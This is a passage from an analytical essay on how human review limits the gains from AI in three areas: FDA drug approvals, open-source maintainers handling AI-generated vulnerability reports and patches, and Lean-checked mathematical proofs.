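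Much of the speed seems to have come from giving these drugs more staff. CSPI cites a report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. This suggests that a normal ten-month review is slow partly because reviewers divide their time among several applications. Suppose a division has five applications that each need the whole team for two months. If the team works on all five in parallel, each takes ten months. If it finishes them one at a time, they take two, four, six, eight and ten months, or six on average, with no extra staff. Real reviews are harder to schedule this way because specialists can't always swap tasks and companies need time to answer questions. A nearly finished application would also be delayed if the team set it aside for two months to review a voucher drug. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s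 National Priority Voucher Program* raises the same concern about drugs without vouchers.

By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with national priority vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. McGovern also cites a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the programme, but the US health department denies having done so. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner left in May. According to Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, career scientists again oversee the timelines of the nine drugs still waiting, and a council of political appointees that had discussed the applications has stopped meeting. Critics had objected to that council and to giving vouchers to companies that had agreed drug prices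 with the White House.

### What a faster review is worth

If a drug takes nine years to develop and one year to review, removing the review makes the programme only 1.11 times faster. The 1992 law had at most about the same effect, since cutting approval from 27 months to 14 also gives a speedup of 1.11 when development takes nine years. A one-year review matters far more if development becomes shorter.

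| | 12-month review | 2-month review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine years of earlier steps | 10 years (1×) | 9.2 years (1.09×) | 9 years (1.11×) |
| One year of earlier steps | 2 years (5×) | 1.2 years (8.6×) | 1 year (10×) |

Most drugs are far from the second row because their trials take so long. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was an exception, taking about 11 months, including an 18-day review. A 12-month review would have doubled that total.

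### Twice as many applications

Suppose the FDA can review 100 applications a year and receives 80. If applications double to 160 and capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 60 a year. After three years, 180 applications are waiting, and a new one waits 1.8 years before its review starts.

AI can raise the reviewers' capacity, but only for the tasks it speeds up. Suppose they spend 60% of their time reading, checking calculations and drafting, and the other 40% on meetings, inspections and decisions that AI doesn't shorten.

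| Speed of reading, checking and drafting | Applications the FDA can review per year | Utilisation with 160 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 160% |
| 2 times faster | 143 | 112% |
| 5 times faster | 192 | 83% |
| Instant | 250 | 64% |

In this example, AI has to make reading, checking and drafting six times faster just to bring the load back to its original 80%. If AI also leads companies to submit longer files, the reviewers need even more help.

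In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant that can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The following month, staff told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that didn't exist, so they had to check its answers. The *CNPV Dashboard* says the agency is also exploring AI agents for parts of the review such as the filing checklist. These uses save some work, but nobody has shown a sixfold gain across all the reading, checking and drafting a review needs.

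Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the FDA has more than 1,000 vacancies after the layoffs and departures of 2025, and drug companies are finding the agency harder to deal with. A lawyer she quotes doesn't expect a quick recovery. New reviewers also need training, so even large fees can't add capacity immediately.

Drug applications can't increase as quickly as journal submissions can, because a company needs trial results before it can apply, and those take years. Approvals haven't surged so far. The FDA approved 58 novel drugs and biological products in 2025, and the drug centre's novel approvals were close to their five-year average. The agency therefore probably has several years to fill its vacancies and test its tools before AI-designed drugs add much to its workload. Requests to start human trials would rise first, which would give the agency some warning.

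If the FDA fell behind anyway, its published review times might not show it. A rejection meets the deadline too, so overloaded reviewers could reject borderline applications and let companies resubmit, which would keep first-cycle review times on target while total time to approval grew. Reviewers could also check each application less thoroughly, as in the queue models of AI-assisted work.

### Reading time and responsibility

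Someone at the FDA has to answer for each approval, but the formal sign-off seems to take little time. Under the voucher plan, the council met one to two weeks before the target date, and CSPI notes that the deputy chief medical officer would get the background material as little as three days before the meeting. Sign-off therefore can't explain most of a ten-month review.

But responsibility also slows the work before the sign-off, because a reviewer who has to defend a recommendation can't just trust a summary. In the Tzield review, AI might have found the worrying reports sooner, but the FDA would still have needed Sanofi's answers and had to decide how much risk was acceptable. It is hard to say how many months of an ordinary review go into such judgements. Foundayo's 71-day review, which received far more attention than usual, suggests that some drugs don't need most of the standard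 year.

Even an unlimited review couldn't answer some questions, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. When it approved Foundayo, FDA (2026) required Eli Lilly to complete nine more studies, including three of children and two of pregnant women. Another will track cases of a rare thyroid cancer for at least 15 years, with a final report due in August 2043.

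## Software: code reviewers and open-source maintainers

A company can tell one of its programmers to review a colleague's code today, but it can't order a volunteer to do the same, even when its products depend on the volunteer's software. AI tools now create large amounts of work for both, so software lets us directly compare a queue that managers control with one that nobody controls.

Anyone can read, use and propose changes to the code of open-source software, but a project's maintainers decide which changes enter the official version. Companies employ some maintainers, but many work unpaid in their spare time. Their code runs in phones, cars and cloud systems, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, so their delays also hold up other people.

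### From written code to released code

AI speeds up writing code far more than the steps that follow. At a company, a programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads before it is merged into the shared code. Automatic tests check that the program still works. The company then releases a new version, and customers install it, sometimes months later.

Review inside a company can be quick. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reported that the median change at Google got through review in under four hours. But AI gives reviewers more to read. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) found that programmers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more pull requests in randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The estimate is imprecise, and the assistants were much weaker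 than today's.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported a larger effect in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), using records from more than 10,000 developers. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but each review took 91% longer. By Little's law, about 3.8 times as many changes were in review at once. These developers finished only 21% more tasks, and Faros found no clear company-wide improvement. The figures come from Faros's own customers and show only a correlation, since teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways.

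In the following example, the increase in review time comes from Faros and the other numbers are invented. The company in the example releases a new version once a week.

| | Before AI (working hours) | Writing 10 times faster | Review also 91% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Review | 8 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average wait for the weekly release | 20 | 20 | 20 |
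| Total | 46 | 31.6 | 38.9 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.46 | 1.18 |

The programmer writes the change ten times faster, but it reaches customers only 1.18 times faster. If the company also released each change as soon as it passed its tests, the total time would fall to 18.9 hours, 2.4 times faster than before AI. Changing the release schedule would help more than further improvements in the AI, if customers can cope with frequent updates.

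Software failures offset some of the remaining gain. Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers for its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Heavier AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more failed releases and unplanned repairs. A year earlier, the programme had linked AI use to both slower delivery and less stable software, so teams may be learning to use the tools. Google sells such tools, and the survey relies on what people say about their own teams.

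### Companies can add people

In 2026 AI models became good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

Large software companies fixed flaws at a much higher rate than before. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, collected some of their figures in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In the spring, Microsoft fixed 167 security flaws in what was then a near-record update, and Google fixed 127 in its Chrome browser, up from 30. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed 622 in its July update, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. A volunteer project couldn't have brought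 in that many people. These counts measure how many flaws were fixed, so they are only weak evidence of how long each one waited.

Even with money to pay for it, checking AI findings is expensive. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting through them would take 1,780 hours, roughly a working year for one engineer, and cost about $128,000 before anything was repaired. The half hour is an assumption, but even at three minutes per finding, the engineers' time would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

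Some companies have found more than they can handle. Quincy Castro of the software security firm Chainguard said that banks with access to the best models were finding vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*

Companies also depend on open-source components that they don't control. Zorz relays a warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery that each component needs its own patch and release, in sequence. If one component uses another, the inner one may have to be fixed and released before the outer one can follow. Three such releases, each with a two-week wait, would add six weeks to the critical path, however quickly the company does its own part.

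### Project Glasswing's two queues

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving a small group of organisations access to its strongest model for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, using its Claude models. Anthropic (2026) gives counts for each stage of that work.

| Stage | Who does it | Count on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claude models | 37,966 candidates |
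| Checking | Six outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, of which 6,009 judged real |
| Disclosure | Anthropic and the security firms | 5,087 reports to 680 projects |
| Reply | Maintainers | 3,635 reports acknowledged |
| Repair | Maintainers | 629 flaws patched |

Claude produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet. Security firms reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings.

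Maintainers also have a backlog, having patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. If Anthropic hired enough people to check every candidate flaw by Christmas, most of the backlog would move from the security firms to the maintainers. A finding is useful only once it has been checked and patched, so faster checking helps only as far as maintainers can keep up.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company's teams consider how many reports a maintainer already has when deciding whom to contact. Some reports therefore wait at Anthropic instead of in a maintainer's inbox. But the flaws they describe remain unfixed in the meantime, and someone else with a similar model may find them.

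### How many flaws have been repaired

The security company VulnCheck gives a much harsher account of the same project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
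| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 | +1,668 |

These figures amount to almost 800 new findings for every new fix. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, calls the result a staggering failure.

Dividing the 217 fixes by the 37,966 candidate flaws gives 0.6%, but that ratio can't measure how fast maintainers work. About 32,900 of the candidates had not reached a maintainer, or no longer counted as reports because Anthropic had classed them as duplicates or withdrawn them. Most of the unfixed candidates were still waiting for Anthropic and its security firms.

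For most of the entries counted as "made public," Anthropic publishes only a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets people confirm later what it knew and when. It adds a status and a severity rating once it has told the maintainer, and names the project only when the agreed period of secrecy ends.

VulnCheck's count of fixes is also too low. On the same date, Anthropic counted 629 patched flaws, almost three times VulnCheck's figure. This is probably because Anthropic withholds details of many repaired flaws until the secrecy period ends, so their ledger entries don't yet show the repair. Anthropic also updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so the change over eight weeks is a poor measure of recent work. VulnCheck's search of public records found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes it took from the ledger.

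More than half of the ledger's entries, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, were also recent, having appeared since 8 September. Maintainers often have 90 days to repair a flaw before its details become public, so a two-month-old report without a fix may still be on schedule.

Anthropic counts a ledger entry as a duplicate if it describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. If someone else had already reported the flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, and the number of withdrawn entries rose by only 174. The jump in duplicates is therefore more a sign that Claude reported one flaw several times than, as Garrity reads it, a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

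Garrity has a stronger case for doubting the 94.2% figure, which is the share of reviewed findings that the security firms judged real. Anthropic includes in that figure flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so a finding can count as real without being useful to the person who receives it.

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so both have something to gain here. But even Anthropic's numbers show a long wait. Maintainers patched about 90 of the reported flaws per month after the April launch, and 4,458 reports remained unpatched. At that pace, clearing the rest would take about four years. The true figure is probably lower, since many reports won't need a security fix, but new ones keep arriving.

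### Skipping the human check

In October 2026 Anthropic stopped checking reports of flaws before sending them to projects that agreed to receive them unchecked. Its OSS Scanner examines a project's code for free and sends the results straight to the maintainers. *OSS Scanner* describes the service as an optional fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can pause these unchecked reports, which carry no 90-day deadline.

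*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an early test in which professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

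curl had a different experience. curl transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Stenberg said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 reports that VulnCheck describes, curl's team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. So only six of the 25 with a verdict, or 24%, held up, compared with 88% in Anthropic's test.

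The two results are consistent. Anthropic's test used only findings rated high severity, while people have searched curl's code for so long that few serious flaws may be left. Outside testers and maintainers also check different things. A tester can confirm that a program crashes, but a maintainer knows whether an attacker could cause that crash in normal use. In Stenberg's experience, AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding what matters for security. Some of the 19 rejected reports may have described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

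Sending reports without checking them first also let duplicates through. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault. By 2 November, it had lowered that count to 3,225. Anthropic says it removed many findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports they didn't need. Anthropic's part of the process became faster, partly because maintainers took over the sorting.

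### A maintainer's day

curl used to pay people who found security flaws. Stenberg ended the payments early in 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports about problems that didn't exist. One described a crash in a function that curl doesn't have.

Later that year the reports improved, but they kept coming. Stenberg says each one takes hours to days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones because they deserve a serious reading. Different people run the same tools and find the same flaws. Curl's team can usually repair a flaw quickly once it's confirmed. Ordinary bug reports and proposed changes haven't surged the way security reports have.

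Other projects report similar increases. Poireault writes that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. If each message takes four hours, the work has grown from 36 hours a month to 280, which is almost two full-time jobs. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of repeated reports.

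AI-written code puts a similar burden on experienced volunteers. Xu and colleagues studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced its AI assistant, Copilot (*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, 2025). Less experienced contributors produced more code, but it needed more rework. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. A project can therefore receive more contributions while its core developers have less time to write code.

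### OpenAI's 948 kernel patches

OpenAI tried sending patches along with its bug reports. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which it published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated a patch for each. The flaws could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million in computing, or about $1,270 per flaw.

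OpenAI's system generated 948 patches for flaws in the Linux kernel, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The headline calls the flaws "patched", but a generated patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install the new version. OpenAI says the maintainers are moving quickly, and Fadilpašić reports that about a third of the flaws were under public discussion, but neither statement gives the number of patches accepted.

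Some of OpenAI's patches may not work. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a researcher at the password company 1Password, whose team asked AI models to repair six serious flaws. The team chose flaws less than two months old so that the models couldn't have memorised the official repairs. About half of the patches failed. If the same share of OpenAI's patches failed, some 470 would be usable. But six flaws are a small sample, and OpenAI's system may test its patches better.

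The kernel's maintainers could probably handle that many good patches. Each new version used to fix about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities, but version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to figures from the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman reported in a forum post, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*. All 948 of OpenAI's flaws would be less than two-thirds of that. The two-week period for adding new code to version 7.4 also brought a record 19,671 changes, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026).

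The Linux kernel project has roughly tripled its security fixes per version, while curl's maintainers are struggling to read the reports they receive. The difference is partly that companies such as chipmakers and cloud providers employ many kernel developers. AI also writes some of the kernel's fixes. In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. The kernel maintainers have also reduced future work by deleting old code. TechSpot reports that they removed a batch of outdated drivers and all support for ISDN, an old telephone technology.

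A Linux kernel reviewer stopped reviewing memory-management code because there were too many poor AI patches and too few people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. More recently, Torvalds has seen signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports. A peak would be consistent with current models being able to find only a limited number of old flaws, in which case a stronger model could find more.

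### Patches, evidence and pay

A ready-made patch may save a maintainer little time. Suppose a maintainer needs eight hours to assess a report and two to repair the flaw. A perfect patch that needed no checking would cut the total from ten hours to eight. If each patch takes an hour to check and half of them fail, the maintainer spends an hour checking and, on average, another hour on repairs, so the total is still ten hours.

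Better evidence, such as a working demonstration of the flaw, shortens the assessment, which is the longer step. If a demonstration halves the assessment time, the total falls from ten hours to six. Arapov told Pogorelec that such a demonstration is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify the report right away. It helps less with deciding whether the flaw matters for security, the question that caused most of curl's rejections. To answer that, the sender has to know what the project promises its users.

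Through its *Patch the Planet* programme, OpenAI pays engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits to do this work before a report reaches the maintainer. The engineers reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates and compare the finding with the project's own security rules. They then write a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for web programs, fixed the reported flaws almost immediately. This shows that volunteers can respond quickly when someone else has done the sorting, though one project doesn't establish a typical response time.

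A serious flaw can take months to fix, even with plenty of help. An October 2026 update to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers led the repairs while security companies prepared protections for users before the flaws became public. Some of that wait was deliberate, because announcing the repair on the first day would have told attackers where to look. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then drew up a five-stage plan for future cases, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

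Maintainers still see little of the money. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). According to TNW (2026), the fund consists of credits, with grants for patching flaws, automating scans and repairs, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits buy more AI work, but a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere needs a salary to review more of it. Zorz reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many volunteer projects, took in $2.4 million in 2024. Stenberg's talk describes open-source projects as understaffed, underfunded and overworked.

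### The cost of hurry

A fix protects users only after they install it. Moody's found that organisations typically take about three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. A maintainer who cuts the time to write a fix from four weeks to one therefore shortens the total wait from about 17 weeks to only 14, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

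Organisations can install patches faster by testing them less, but a patch can break a working system. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reports by CNBC and The Wall Street Journal as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking things. The timing doesn't prove that hurried patches caused every outage. Large organisations also had failures before AI, and these organisations were installing far more patches than usual, so more patches would fail even if each one were as safe as before.

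How much testing to skip depends on the flaw. Of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of attackers using only two. For most of the others, another week of testing the patch would probably have done little harm. But it is hard to know in advance which flaws can't wait, and attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its published patch. A bank might install a patch for an exposed public website the same day but spend a month testing one for an internal printing system.

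## Mathematics: checking proofs without human referees

A computer can do nearly all of the outside checking that a mathematical proof needs, which it can't do for a drug or a car. Each step of a proof either follows from the earlier ones or it doesn't, and a computer can check them all if someone writes them out in enough detail. This leaves much less to human judgment than a security flaw does, where a maintainer has to decide how much the flaw matters and how long to test the patch.

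### Referees and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematics journals ask one or more specialists to referee a submitted paper. Referees are unpaid, and only a few people may be qualified to read a hard paper. In surveys by the American Mathematical Society, the median time from submission to acceptance has typically been between six months and a year and a half, depending on the journal.

Long proofs can take much longer to referee. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages and relied on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they couldn't check all the calculations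 and had run out of energy to continue. The journal published it in 2005.

Hales wanted certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write out the whole argument for proof assistants, programs that check every logical step. His team finished in August 2014. The machine check removed the remaining doubt, but the project took 11 years, more than twice as long as the refereeing. The team spent most of that time translating the argument by hand into steps small enough for a computer to check. AI can now do much of this translation.

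| Proof | Who translated it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Hales's team | 11 years, to 2014 |
| A theorem that Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of | A team led by Johan Commelin | 19 months, to July 2022 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's AI agents | 11 days, announced in September 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, again | Anthropic's AI agents | 30 hours, announced in November 2026 |

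The dates for Scholze's theorem come from Lee (2026), *(auto)formalization, but why*, and the Fermat times come from *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics. The proofs differ in length and difficulty, so only the last two rows can be compared directly.

Individual mathematicians can use the same method. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how to check one's own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Authors who do this before submitting could avoid a round of review with the referee.

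### What a proof assistant checks

The proof assistant in most of these recent cases is Lean. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language. The definitions usually come from Mathlib, a shared library that human experts have checked.
2. A person or an AI model writes the proof as code.
3. Lean expands the code into elementary steps. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.
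4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on where a proof came from or how plausible it looks. Users can also export the proof and run it through a different checker, as Lean's creator notes (de Moura 2026, *Lean*).

But Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless translation that uses "natural numbers" is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, though it would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement true but easier than the real problem is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept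 a proof.

A person who knows Lean can spot the zero in seconds, but other statements take far more reading. In late 2026 the start-up Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most irregular groups. He writes that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

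Lean also can't tell whether a theorem is interesting. Someone still has to decide which problems deserve the effort.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Journals would need 1,444 referee reports to get two for each manuscript, and one manuscript is 199 pages long.

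About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. That leaves roughly 250 main theorems stated in Lean, about a third of the papers. OpenAI counted more, 300 of 719, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

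The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that code protects against such errors, because all three withdrawals trace back to a single mistake, and a randomly chosen paper had a 55% chance of lacking code anyway. The better reason to trust the papers with code is that a Lean proof with a wrong sign in a step that matters wouldn't compile.

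Unchecked results in the release also hold up others. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. Anyone checking that paper has to wait until both are confirmed.

Mathematicians split up the work informally, mostly by looking at results in their own fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. Someone else repeated the Lean check of the 199-page paper, which rules out a large region where zeros of the Riemann zeta function could have been. That check was relatively easy to trust because the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition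 of the function.

Most of the release got less attention. When Buzzard wrote on 12 November, five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically tested whether the code proved what the papers stated. He had no reason to expect failures. Nothing prevented anyone from running the tests, but someone still had to make the effort.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Proofs can be checked much faster when people care enough about the result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function's zeros lie, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified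 the proof the next day, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

They worked through four questions Buzzard had set out eight days earlier. The details come from two Chinese reports, 澎湃科技's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) and 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026).

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, where Lean experts and number theorists had reviewed it |
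| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got identical proof files; each needed about 100 GB of memory |
| Does it prove that statement? | The community wrote a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that the statements matched |
| Could Lean itself be wrong? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof; one took 3 minutes and another 28 |

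The last question matters because Lean's official kernel has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Its developers fixed the bug within four hours of finding it. The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge also announced a proof of a more general version, which hadn't yet gone through the same process.

Very little of this work required anyone to understand the proof. People could compile the code in parallel, and they had read the statement, the only step that needed expert judgement, before the proof existed. Equipment can still cause delays. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't confirm anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

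Proofs without code have taken longer to be accepted. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check settled the matter in November 2026, 13 years after the announcement. Rejection can be quick because one serious error is enough to reject a proof, while accepting one requires somebody to vouch for every page. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without Lean code. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

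These are famous problems, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary paper waits. Awarding the prize for the Riemann hypothesis will also take longer than checking the proof did. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million, requires formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before it considers an award. The two-year wait is deliberate, like the waiting periods for a mortgage.

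### When a machine can replace the outside check

If a paper takes a year to write and a year to referee, writing it instantly makes the process at most twice as fast. If a one-day machine check also replaces the referee, the process can be up to 730 times as fast. A gain that large requires a complete test, so that passing it leaves nothing else to check. The test must also take little effort compared with the work it checks, and the people who would otherwise do the checking must trust it.

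| Test | Complete | Cheap | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of a well-reviewed statement | Yes, for correctness | Yes | Yes |
| Software test suite | No, it covers only cases someone thought of | Yes | Partly |
| Simulated drug trial | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Real drug trial | No, it can miss rare or late side effects | No | Yes, for most decisions |
| Customer survey | No | Yes | Partly |

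Software comes closest to mathematics in how much can be checked automatically, but companies still have colleagues review code because a program can pass its tests without doing what its users need.

Drug safety does not meet the completeness condition, because only observation can settle whether a drug damages the liver. Whether a theorem follows from its axioms, by contrast, depends only on the axioms and the rules of logic. One could write down axioms for the human body and prove in Lean that a drug is safe, but the proof would be no better than the axioms. The mistake would be of the same kind as allowing zero in the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, except that nobody knows how to correct the statement about the body.

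Demand for a product is harder still to test in advance. A carmaker can use software to prove that two parts won't collide, but not that anyone will like the car. People may say in a survey that they would buy it and then not buy it. The complete test is to put the car on sale, which comes after all the waiting the company hoped to avoid.

### Understanding takes longer

Many mathematicians object that they were never mainly waiting to learn whether a proof was correct. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in formal proof argue that a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it. They describe a Lean proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions that the company Math, Inc. had AI write. The team already working on that proof tried to clean up the AI's code, found it more trouble than it was worth and started again, still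 with help from AI.

They also criticise OpenAI's October papers, calling them astonishing and important but mostly impenetrable. The mathematicians advising OpenAI seem to agree that much remains to be done, and called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

A 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take someone 20 years to read at 50 pages every working day. People will have to find a shorter version first, probably with AI's help. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Journals also seem to want an explanation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's system has sometimes produced a complete proof in about 24 hours, and human mathematicians then write the accompanying academic paper.

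But later work may not require anyone to understand the proofs it builds on. A mathematician or an AI system can import a checked theorem into a new Lean proof and rely on its statement without reading its proof. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite its result on the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues link to a later paper that builds on that result. People can also work to some extent with proofs they don't fully understand, as Commelin's team did when it verified and simplified Scholze's proof.

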